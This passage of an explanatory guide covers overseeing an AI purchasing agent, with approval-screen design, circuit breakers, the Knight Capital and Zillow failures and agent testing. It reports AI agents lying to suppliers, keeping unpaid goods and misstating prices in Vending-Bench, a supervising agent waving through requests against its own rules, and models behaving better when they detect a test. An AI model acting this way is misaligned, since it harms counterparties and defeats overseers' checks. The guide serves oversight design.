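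Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole. The wholesaler's reviewer could read one page with all 30 orders for the dairy supplier instead of 30 separate requests. Duplicates would be easier to find because they appear next to each other. But Smith's grocery cart was also a batch, and he approved the eggs with everything else. So the page should show what has changed since the last comparable batch, and the reviewer should be able to refuse one order without holding up the other 29.

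### What the approval screen should show

A screen that displays only the supplier, product, quantity and price gives the reviewer little to check. Suppose the agent fails to count 40 cases of yogurt already on order and requests 68 more. The screen below would let the reviewer see the error.

| On the screen | Today's yogurt order |
|---|---|
| Agent's order | 68 cases, $2,040 |
| Formula's answer | 28 cases |
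| In the warehouse | 50 cases, counted yesterday |
| Already on order | 40 cases |
| Expected sales over the next five days | 100 cases |
| Reason for review | 40 cases more than the formula |
| Free cancellation ends | 11:10 |

The order is 40 cases larger than the formula's result, and 40 cases are already on order. A reviewer who sees both numbers can infer that the system probably failed to subtract the cases already on order. The date of the stock count matters because an old count could be wrong even if every other figure is right.

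The purchasing system should fill in this screen from the company's own records. If the agent writes the summary, it will leave out the same 40 cases. The *Singapore Consensus* also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks in which harmless-looking summaries exploit a reviewer's automation bias. An agent that has read a dishonest supplier's email could produce such a summary even if its software has no fault.

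Better information doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in a long list of the agent's steps. With a new screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. The tasks involved answering questions, and the assumptions behind an answer can be hard to verify. An order has more definite facts to compare, so a good screen might help more, but a business should test whether it improves decisions rather than rely on reviewers' opinions of it.

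Labels such as "checked" can make approvers more likely to wave orders through. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treated passed tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. A green tick beside the yogurt order might mean only that its value is below $5,000, so the label "below value limit" would be more accurate and less reassuring.

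If approving takes one click and refusing opens a form, a tired reviewer will approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting people choose between denying a single action and ruling out a whole approach. If the wholesaler's reviewer can only refuse today's 68 cases, the same mistake will recur tomorrow morning. The reviewer also needs a way to stop all yogurt orders until someone restores the missing record.

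### Asking for an estimate or a reason

A reviewer who sees "68 cases" before making an estimate may start from that number and adjust it too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. One remedy is to hide the agent's quantity until the reviewer has entered an estimate. For the yogurt, the screen would show the stock, the open orders and expected sales. A reviewer who enters 30 and then sees 68 will probably question the difference.

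The evidence for having approvers record their own estimate before seeing the AI's is mixed. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. The method can therefore reduce justified as well as unjustified trust. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend it, acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

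At the wholesaler, an estimate that takes one extra minute adds about $33 a day to the cost of reviewing 50 orders. It pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by at least three percentage points and doesn't lead the reviewer to stop more good orders. But it catches only errors large enough to stand out from a rough guess, such as 68 cases instead of 28. It won't reveal a 2% overcharge, and software already calculates the correct quantity better than most people do. The estimate is most useful when the formula has little data, as with a new product.

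Requiring a written reason also slows people down. In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, students showed less automation bias if they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. In an office, the requirement can easily have the opposite effect. Approving becomes quicker than refusing if only refusals need a reason, and reviewers soon learn to type "OK" if every order needs one. None of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed recorded reasons effectively.

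Asking the approver a specific question helps with both problems. When an order is 40 cases above the formula, the system could require the approver to answer "What will use the extra 40 cases?" before approving it. Another employee can check an answer like "Promotion on Saturday", and having no answer is a good reason to refuse the order. The wholesaler should save such questions for orders that depart from the formula or exceed a certain value, because approvers will start to click through a question that appears 50 times a day.

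### Rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks. The results from Mackworth's clock and the Claude Code testers support limiting how long someone reviews without a break, although neither experiment tested rotation. The wholesaler could have one person review 25 orders in the morning and a second person review 25 in the afternoon, which costs almost nothing if both already work there.

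Rotation can also separate orders that belong together. If the agent orders 68 cases of yogurt on Monday and 88 on Tuesday, two reviewers might each approve one large order, while a single reviewer who saw both would be more likely to notice the problem. A reviewer from another department may also not know that the hotel down the road has closed. It makes sense to divide the work by supplier or product group, so that the same two or three people alternate on goods they know, and to show recent orders for the same product on the screen.

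Reviewers need to practice calculating orders themselves to keep their skills. Each could calculate a few orders a week without seeing the agent's answer and then compare the results. At five minutes each, five orders take less than half an hour. The business would also learn who can still set an order correctly if the agent has to stop for a day. There is little direct evidence on how much practice is enough, so reviewers' results are a better guide than any fixed number.

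### Protecting people who refuse

A reviewer who is afraid to refuse orders adds little, even with a well-designed screen. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the reviewer not benefit from an approval and that employers remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. At the wholesaler, a sales manager whose bonus depends on full shelves should not decide whether an oversized order goes out. The reviewer also should not need that manager's permission to hold an order while someone checks the stock.

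Some evidence that incentives matter comes from the retail research described earlier, in which managers' stocking choices followed store owners' preferences and became worse. That pressure led people to reject good products, so pressure can cause wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals. A company should judge a refusal by what the reviewer knew at the time. If the screen showed an order for 68 cases when the formula gave 28, holding the order was reasonable even if a real promotion turns out to explain the difference.

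Rewarding refusals would be a mistake. If the reviewer stopped all 50 flagged orders, the wholesaler would avoid $1,200 in losses from the three wrong ones but lose $4,700 in sales from the 47 good ones, at $100 each. Bonuses for errors caught have a similar flaw, because a reviewer could raise the count by disputing trivial differences. It is safer to record both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and to discuss them without tying pay to the number of either.

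Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether review times or the rate of disagreement fall over a session, which could show when a reviewer needs a break. They also note that this is workplace surveillance and that a measure can stop being useful once people know about it. For example, a reviewer who must spend at least a minute on each order can wait a minute and then approve it without checking it.

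### An AI approver

An AI approver can also wave requests through, even though software doesn't get tired. As described earlier, Project Vend's supervising agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. According to Anthropic, it refused more than a hundred, so it must have approved more than 800. It did so despite having announced strict rules, including a minimum margin of 50%. Some mornings, staff found that it and the shopkeeping agent had chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop began making money despite the supervisor.

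The two agents shared an underlying model, so the supervisor probably had the same tendency to please customers and judged the shopkeeper's generous proposals reasonable. It also read the shopkeeper's arguments and was responsible for running the shop, so it worked with the shopkeeper as much as it checked its decisions.

The automated check in Claude Code also runs on a Claude model, but it decides only whether to block an action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the check into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of web pages and files, which may contain hidden instructions. When the developers included this material, the check did worse on a set of actions in which an agent had gone too far.

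An early version of the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A purchasing approver could make the same error by treating a manager's message, "Sort out the yogurt for the weekend," as consent to an agent's order for 280 cases.

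Suppose an AI approver performed equally well on all 1,000 of the wholesaler's orders. It would block about four of the five wrong ones and about four good ones. A person could then review only the blocked orders, about eight a day, half of them wrong, and would be much less likely to lose concentration than when reviewing 50 orders with three errors.

Nobody has shown that an AI approver can do this with purchase orders. A command to delete a database looks dangerous by itself, but the approver needs stock records to see that 68 cases of yogurt is too many. It should get those records directly from the company's database. It should also see the person's instructions and the proposed order, but not the agent's reasons or the supplier's emails. If the records are wrong, the approver will be wrong too. Using a different underlying model from the agent's may help, if tests show that the two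 fail on different orders. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and the purchasing equivalents are long contracts and new suppliers.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, a company that provides a *high-risk* AI system must supply it in a way that helps the people overseeing it "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the article doesn't prescribe a particular screen design or a maximum number of approvals.

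Just knowing about automation bias may not help reviewers much if they have three minutes per order and a manager who complains about delays. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The company that uses the system controls much of that context.

Ordinary purchasing usually falls outside Article 14 because it isn't high-risk under the act. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system can be high-risk because it is connected with a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or because it serves a listed purpose in one of eight sensitive areas. These areas include critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. Buying yogurt for a warehouse is not a listed purpose. An agent that also hired staff, as the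 one at Andon Labs' shop did, would need a separate assessment for that task.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for systems in the eight listed areas and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

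If a wholesaler in the EU used AI to score how attentively each reviewer reads orders, that system could be high-risk under the act, even though the buying agent is not. The act's employment category includes AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior.

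## Automatic stops and safe restarts

A fault in a buying agent can send hundreds of wrong orders in a few minutes, far more than a reviewer could check in that time. Each order may be under the single-order cap, and a cumulative cap blocks only the orders that would exceed it. A circuit breaker stops the agent when spending is unusual, since this is a sign that the agent itself is faulty, and keeps it stopped until a person has found the cause.

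### The parts of a circuit breaker

The wholesaler has to choose six settings.

| Part | Wholesaler's choice |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Value of all orders sent |
| Time window | The last 60 minutes |
| Trip level | $200,000, twice the normal amount |
| What stops | The agent's new orders and its messages to suppliers |
| Who is told | The reviewer on duty, by phone, then the purchasing manager if nobody answers within five minutes |
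| Who may restart | The purchasing manager, together with a technician |

The purchasing system should measure spending from its own records, not the agent's. An order should count from the moment it goes out, because a breaker that counted invoices might trip weeks late. Cancelled orders should count too, since an agent that repeatedly orders and cancels the same goods also needs attention.

The stop has to cover emails, because a supplier may treat an email as an order. It should not block cancellations, which staff will need at once. Any employee should be able to stop the agent, but only a few should be able to restart it. The agent should have no way to reset the breaker.

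### A tenfold fault

The wholesaler normally spends $100,000 an hour. Suppose a fault makes the agent spend $1 million an hour. When the fault starts, orders from the previous 60 minutes total $100,000. This 60-minute total then rises by $15,000 a minute, so it reaches $200,000 after 6 minutes and 40 seconds. In that time the agent sends about 139 orders, including $100,000 worth that the wholesaler doesn't want. If a person notices the fault after three hours, the unwanted orders total $2.7 million.

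In general, let r be normal spending per hour, W the window in hours, T the trip level, and m the factor by which the fault multiplies spending. If the breaker trips within one window of the fault's start, then

time to trip = (T − rW)/((m − 1)r)

unwanted orders = T − rW

The second formula doesn't contain m. A fault that multiplies spending by 100 trips the breaker in 36 seconds, but the breaker still lets through $100,000 of unwanted orders, give or take the last order.

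Free cancellation also makes an early stop more valuable. If ordering stops after seven minutes, the wholesaler can still cancel every unwanted order, but after three hours, the orders from the first hour are binding. Those include $900,000 of unwanted goods, which cost the wholesaler $450,000 because it loses half the value of a wrong order. While staff work out what happened, another $15,000 of unwanted goods becomes binding every minute.

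A fault that multiplies spending by 1.9 never trips this breaker, although it wastes $90,000 an hour. A second breaker, set at $1 million over 24 hours, would trip after about 2 hours and 13 minutes, with $200,000 of unwanted orders. A fault confined to yogurt would trip neither breaker, because ordering ten times the usual 20 cases adds only $5,400 a day to a total of $800,000.

### Shorter windows and false trips

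A shorter window limits the damage but makes false trips more likely, because a few large orders can double the total in five minutes but not in an hour. The table assumes that orders arrive at random and that their values follow an exponential distribution (many small, a few large). Each trip level is twice normal spending.

| Window | Trip level | Unwanted orders before a tenfold fault trips it | False trips |
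|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $16,667 | $8,333 | About five a day |
| 15 minutes | $50,000 | $25,000 | About one every two weeks |
| 60 minutes | $200,000 | $100,000 | Practically none |

Real orders often come in batches, for instance just before a supplier's deadline, so a real business would have more false trips than this. It can reduce them by comparing spending with the same hour on the same weekday in earlier weeks.

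If a false trip stops ordering for an hour, 125 orders are delayed. If one in ten of those misses a deadline and each miss costs $95, as with the yogurt, the wholesaler loses about $1,200. With the 15-minute window, losses from false trips come to about $27,000 a year. The shorter window prevents up to $37,500 of losses each time the agent runs away. If suppliers treated orders as binding on receipt, the shorter window would pay for itself with one such fault every 17 months. Since the wholesaler can cancel for free, it does better with the 60-minute window.

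### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because nothing automatically stopped the software that sent its orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock-market regulator, describes what happened. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

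A Knight Capital technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. That server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when they added up to the full amount. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that kept count and had not retested the program. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, the server began sending orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders were filled. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes.

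Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information didn't reach the program sending them. A buying agent that doesn't count the yogurt already on its way fails for the same reason.

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. An alarm therefore needs to reach a particular person who has to respond to it, since everyone in a group can easily ignore an email.

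When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At the average pace of that morning, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

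Knight also had no written procedure for such an incident. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and in one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too. If they had disconnected the system first, Knight would not have lost money from this mistake.

### The rule for stockbrokers

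In the US, the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* already required brokers to have automatic limits. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset total for a customer or the whole firm. They must also reject orders that exceed price or size limits, either individually or "over a short period of time", and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them.

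The rule doesn't apply to purchasing, but a wholesaler can copy most of it. The SEC found that Knight did not compare the orders leaving its system with those that entered it, a check that is especially easy to copy. If shops have asked for 212 deliveries and the agent is sending thousands of purchase orders, something is wrong, whatever the orders are worth.

Purchasing differs from trading in ways that affect the settings. Knight's trades were final within moments, whereas the wholesaler has two hours to cancel. A trader can also resell unwanted shares the same day, perhaps at a loss, but surplus yogurt spoils.

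Stopping also has a delayed cost in purchasing. The wholesaler's 90 cases of yogurt in stock and on order last four and a half days, so if the breaker stops all ordering today, the shelf will not be empty until the fifth day. Until then, a manager who judges the stop by the shelf will think it costs nothing. Missing one day's order costs $95 in lost sales, missing two costs $285, and each further day adds $190.

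### Losses that appear months later

A spending breaker helps when a fault makes the agent buy too much too quickly, but not when the agent buys at the planned pace and pays too much. In that case, the loss appears only when the goods are sold. Zillow, an American property website, had this problem with Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold homes. Zillow set its offers using an algorithm and the judgment of pricing analysts.

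Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that its home-buying business depended on forecasting home prices three to six months ahead (quoted in Fortune, 2021). In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On November 2, it announced that it was closing the business (Zillow, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

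Zillow couldn't wait for losses to reveal a problem. If it bought 9,680 homes a quarter and learned each home's selling price three to six months after buying it, it would buy another 9,700 to 19,400 homes before seeing the first result. RISMedia (2021), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Zillow had about 9,800 homes in stock and 8,200 under contract when it announced the closure.

People may have made the problem worse. Investors alleged that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7% to catch up with competitors, according to a judge's summary in a court order that Zillow (2026) included in a Supreme Court filing. Purchases then more than doubled in a quarter. The investors also alleged that Zillow cut contractors' pay, so contractors took on less work and unrenovated homes piled up. Zillow has agreed to settle the lawsuit for $212.5 million, subject to court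 approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the allegations are right, a check on the algorithm's prices alone would have missed part of the overpayment, so a breaker should measure the price the business actually pays.

### Early indicators

A business that sells its goods long after buying them needs indicators that change sooner than profit. Three would have been useful at Zillow, and the wholesaler can calculate all of them.

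| Indicator | Zillow in 2021 | The wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Stock cover: stock on hand and on order, divided by sales | About 18 months | 5.9 days of yogurt after a correct order |
| Price paid against market price | Many homes listed for less than Zillow had paid, according to the investors | First offers 2% above the best quote |
| Forecast error | A 5.8% gain, then an expected loss of 5% to 7% | A forecast of 24 cases a day when customers buy 20 |

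At its third-quarter pace, Zillow would have needed about 18 months to sell the 18,000 homes it owned or had under contract, but it could forecast prices at most six months ahead. A renovation backlog was slowing sales, so the actual time may have been shorter, but even nine months would have been too long. In the yogurt example, an agent that fails to count the 40 cases already on order raises stock cover to 7.9 days with its first order and 11.3 days with its second. An alarm set at 7.5 days would go off on the first morning, four days before the first oversized delivery.

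Comparing the price paid with the market price matters because of *adverse selection*. Sellers know their own homes and are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If 15% of owners accept a high offer and 5% accept a low one, the company buys one home in ten, which is about Zillow's rate, and overpays by 2.5% on average, even though its estimates are right on average. Darden's *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a business-school teaching case, gives adverse selection as one possible reason for the failure. A buying agent that proposes prices to suppliers faces the same risk.

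Forecast errors should trigger an alarm whether the forecasts are too high or too low. Zillow (2021) told investors that it had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home. In the second quarter it earned 5.8%, almost three times that margin. This raised profits, but it also meant that the forecasts were unreliable. Few companies would halt a business for earning too much, but they could slow its purchases until they understood the error.

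In the yogurt example, such an error can become visible within ten days. Average sales over that period typically differ from true demand by about 1.6 cases a day through chance alone, so a forecast that is 4 cases a day above average sales is probably wrong. The planner should check it without waiting for yogurt to expire.

### From slowing down to stopping everything

A breaker doesn't have to stop all ordering. A false alarm does less harm when the response is milder, so the wholesaler can set a lower threshold for milder responses. An alert at $150,000 an hour would go off by chance only about three times a year, under the same assumptions as before.

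| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Orders look right but come unusually fast | Wrong orders delay good ones |
| Cap quantities | The products and suppliers are right, but the amounts are doubtful | A real promotion runs short |
| Use a simple reorder rule | The agent is unreliable, but the stock records are sound | The rule ignores promotions and seasons |
| Stop one supplier or category | The fault is clearly confined to it | The same fault continues elsewhere unnoticed |
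| Stop everything | Nobody knows the cause, and wrong orders are spreading | Shortages begin within days |

Slowing down a runaway agent works poorly. In the tenfold fault, only one order in ten is wanted, so if the system releases orders at the normal rate of 125 an hour, only 12 or 13 of them are wanted. The wholesaler keeps wasting $90,000 an hour and still runs out of stock. Slowing down makes more sense when spending is 30% above normal and a reviewer needs an hour to find out whether customers are buying more.

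If the agent is at fault, software can keep ordering with the order-up-to formula, as long as the records of stock and open orders are correct.

If the stock figures are doubtful, the wholesaler can follow an even simpler rule and order what customers bought yesterday. This needs only the sales record and doesn't amplify swings in demand. But it preserves any surplus or shortage that existed when the fault began. If the agent has already built the total up to 226 cases instead of 118, the wholesaler should order nothing for five days before switching to this rule. The rule also fails after a stockout, when sales understate demand.

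Ordering by hand can keep a business open, but it can be expensive. After a cyberattack in 2025, the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) took systems offline and switched to manual forecasting, ordering and stock allocation. M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) reports that food sales still grew by 7.8%, but the operating margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%, mainly because of price reductions and waste caused by manual allocation. That fall is worth almost £140 million on those sales. A cyberattack disrupts far more than ordering, so a planned fallback should cost much less. M&S's experience still suggests preparing a simple ordering rule in advance, so that staff don't have to work out thousands of quantities by hand.

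A complete stop can be worse. In June 2025 a cyberattack halted deliveries by United Natural Foods, a large American grocery wholesaler. MIT CTL (2025) puts the interruption at almost ten days and lost sales at $350 million or more, while CyberScoop (2025) reports up to $400 million. Shelves were empty at Whole Foods, one of the company's main customers. Zillow paused its home buying in early 2020 because of the pandemic. Its 2021 annual report says the pause cost $5.5 million and left Zillow with fewer homes to sell in the second half of 2020.

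### Many buyers stopping at once

Breakers at different companies can trip together if the companies use the same software or react to the same event, such as a sudden price rise. A supplier they share then loses many customers at once and gets them all back at once.

Suppose ten wholesalers each buy 20 cases of yogurt a day from one dairy, which can make 250. A price jump trips all ten wholesalers' breakers, halting their orders for two days. The dairy sells nothing, and some of its yogurt may spoil. On the third day, each wholesaler orders 60 cases to catch up. If the dairy has no stock left, it can deliver only 250 of the 600 cases and needs another week to clear the backlog. The wholesalers' agents may treat the late deliveries as a sign of shortage and order still more, starting a bullwhip effect.

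If each wholesaler spread its missed 40 cases over eight days, the combined orders would stay at 250 a day and the dairy could fill them all. The catch-up would be slow, so fresh goods would need priority. A wholesaler can't control the others' breakers, but it can call the supplier when its own breaker trips and agree on a schedule for the missed orders. It can also require two signals for a full stop, such as a high price and unusual spending, so a market-wide price rise alone would trigger only a review.

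### Orders already sent

A stop doesn't affect orders that suppliers already have. Zillow confirmed on October 18, 2021, that it had paused new home purchases, but it still had to buy the homes already under contract. In November it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on those homes, and it expected its inventory of homes to keep growing until the end of the year.

After the tenfold fault, the wholesaler has 139 orders to sort out, and the oldest becomes binding in 1 hour and 53 minutes. At three minutes each, one person would need almost seven hours, so finishing before then takes four reviewers. Cancelling all 139 and resending the 14 or so good ones is quicker but makes work for the suppliers. A sensible compromise is to have software cancel exact duplicates and orders far larger than the formula gives, while people check the rest, starting with those about to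 become binding.

Even when an order is binding, the supplier may agree to delay or split the delivery if staff call early. Staff then have to record the surplus goods as stock on order. If they leave these goods out because the orders were mistakes, the restarted agent will order as though nothing were coming.

### Before restarting

A restart went wrong at Knight in 2011. After a weekend test of its emergency systems, one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The company then added a check for leftover test data but, according to the SEC, didn't consider broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other causes. Ten months later, Power Peg caused erroneous orders that had nothing to do with test data.

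Before the wholesaler restarts its agent, the manager and the technician should complete these checks in order:

1. Find the cause and reproduce the fault on a copy of the system that can't send orders.
2. Correct it, and look for the same fault in other products and on every server.
3. Compare open orders with the suppliers' own lists, and count the stock of affected products.
4. Delete any test data and any orders that the agent prepared during the fault.
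5. Let the agent calculate a set of orders without sending them, and compare the results with the formula.
6. Restart one category, with a person approving its orders, and add the others over the following hours.

If the manager can't find out why the agent failed, the fallback rule should keep running even if the agent is working normally again, because the agent may fail again for the same reason.

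The breaker's trip level also needs adjusting after a stop. After an hour without orders, the breaker's 60-minute window contains no spending, so if the tenfold fault returned, the agent could send $200,000 of orders before the breaker tripped. About $180,000 of that would be unwanted, compared with $100,000 the first time. The same problem occurs every morning when the agent starts work. The system can fix this by setting the trip level at $100,000 plus the normal spending expected in the window so far. The level would then be $100,000 right after a restart and rise to $200,000 over the first hour.

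Catching up after a stop can also trip the breaker even when nothing is wrong. A two-hour stop leaves $200,000 of good orders waiting. If the agent sends them all in the second hour after the restart, on top of the usual $100,000, spending reaches $300,000. If it spreads them over three hours, spending is about $167,000 an hour, below the breaker's $200,000 limit. The agent should recalculate the waiting orders from current stock and send the ones with the nearest deadlines first.

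## How to test whether the safeguards work

A safeguard against rare errors is seldom triggered, so people may not notice if it is broken. Knight Capital's $2 million limit couldn't block any orders, but nothing on an ordinary trading day revealed this. The wholesaler should test its safeguards before the agent buys anything, starting with old records, where a failure loses no money.

### Replaying past orders

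A replay runs old purchase orders through the new limits and records which ones the limits would have held. Suppose the wholesaler replays 20,000 orders from 20 working days. Staff know from returns, write-offs and complaints that 100 of these were wrong. They try two values of k, the allowance in the formula for the largest order.

| Setting | Wrong orders held | Good orders held |
|---|---|---|
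| k = 1.5 | 40 of 100 | 200 |
| k = 1.2 | 50 of 100 | 1,200 |

The tighter cap holds ten more wrong orders, and a reviewer who catches 60% of them saves 10 × 0.6 × $400 = $2,400. The 1,010 extra reviews cost $2,020. If one held order in ten also misses its deadline, and each missed deadline costs $95, delays to the extra 1,000 good orders cost another $9,500, so the wholesaler should keep k at 1.5.

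A replay counts an order as good if nobody noticed its error, such as a 2% overcharge, so staff should also audit a random sample of the orders counted as good. They can add errors that haven't happened yet by corrupting copies of good orders, for instance by changing cases to pallets or deleting the record of the 40 cases already on order. Limits also tend to look better on the orders that staff used to set them, so it is safer to choose k from one month's orders and test it on another's.

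A replay can't reproduce the later effects of holding an order. If the cap had held Monday's yogurt order, the agent would have seen different stock on Tuesday and ordered a different amount.

### Running in parallel without buying

In a *parallel run*, the agent receives live data and prepares orders while the existing buyers or the formula place the real ones. The agent must not have the passwords, cards or email access needed to send its orders. When the two orders differ, a planner decides which is better without knowing which came from the agent, because people react more strongly to errors they attribute to AI.

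A ten-day test would produce about 10,000 orders, about 50 of them wrong, which is enough to reveal common errors. But it may take two months for a promotion, a public holiday and a late delivery to all occur, so it is better to base the length of the test on these events than on the number of orders.

The main weakness of this test is that someone else's sensible orders keep the stock at a healthy level. An agent that ignores open orders will try to order 68 cases of yogurt instead of 28, but the surplus never arrives, so it can't pile up. The wholesaler can correct for this by keeping a second set of stock records, in which the agent's orders arrive four days later and real customers' purchases reduce the stock. These records would show that the agent would have bought 312 cases in four days.

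Suppliers don't answer orders they never receive, so a parallel run doesn't test negotiation or part deliveries either.

### Trying the agent in a simulation

A simulation can show the consequences of bad orders without risking real stock. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business.

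The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a year of running a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine's location, finds suppliers by searching the internet, and orders by email. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms, deliveries come late, and trusted suppliers go out of business. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

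In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, GPT-6 Astra was second with $15,515, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 12th with $9,628, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, though this is a calculation, not a result from human players.

An agent can finish a test with a high balance despite conduct that a real business would regret. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, whose balance averaged $14,428, lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its old supplier's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window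 or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. An auditor can apply the same test to a buying agent's emails.

The agent may also recognize the simulation. 新智元 reports that, according to Andon Labs, Fable 5.2 remembered the paper describing the test and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a setup. The model placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than other models for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score.

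Knowing about a test can also make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. For the older Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment used one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result tentative.

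Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 connected awareness of being tested with a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse. A wholesaler can check for a difference in behavior by comparing the agent's orders in the simulation with those in the parallel run, which uses real data. If the agent is much more timid or more honest in one of them, the parallel run is the better guide.

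### A simulation built from real sales

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator closer to the wholesaler's business. One agent runs 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days, choosing from 1,372 products. Orders take about three days to arrive, goods expire, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. The demand estimates come from six months of sales at a real vending company.

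The study compared five models with a fixed-rule system that, like the wholesaler's formula, used the critical fractile and an order-up-to level. All began with 40,000 yuan.

| Who ran the machines | Cash and stock after 180 days, in yuan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 |
| Fixed rules | 210,970 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 |

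Only the best model ever beat the rules, and it did so in all three of its runs. A business should therefore include its old formula in any simulation, because an agent that makes money may still make less than the software it replaces.

Reading the logs helps explain some of the losses. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. The bundle included 80 units of a product that hadn't sold in that time and already had 2,158 units in the warehouse. Kimi K3's results varied widely between runs, so a single run would have been weak evidence of how it usually performs.

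Shi and colleagues checked their demand model against eight weeks of sales data not used to build it. Its prediction of total sales was within 0.7% of the actual figure, but for a single machine in a single week, the typical error was 47% of sales, compared with 56% for repeating the previous four weeks' average. They didn't check how customers respond to prices or weather, and they assumed the profit margins. The simulator is therefore better evidence about total stock than about whether an agent's price changes would work.

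Neither simulation includes a person who approves orders, and Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent to expect no help. To test its own limits and breaker, the wholesaler would have to add them to a simulator and run the same faults with and without them. It would need a separate test for reviewers.

Real businesses also face customers no simulator has modeled. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents start businesses with real money. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on display were losing money, and they had made 12 sales in total. New businesses often lose money at first, so these results are weak evidence about purchasing.

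### Letting staff try to mislead the agent

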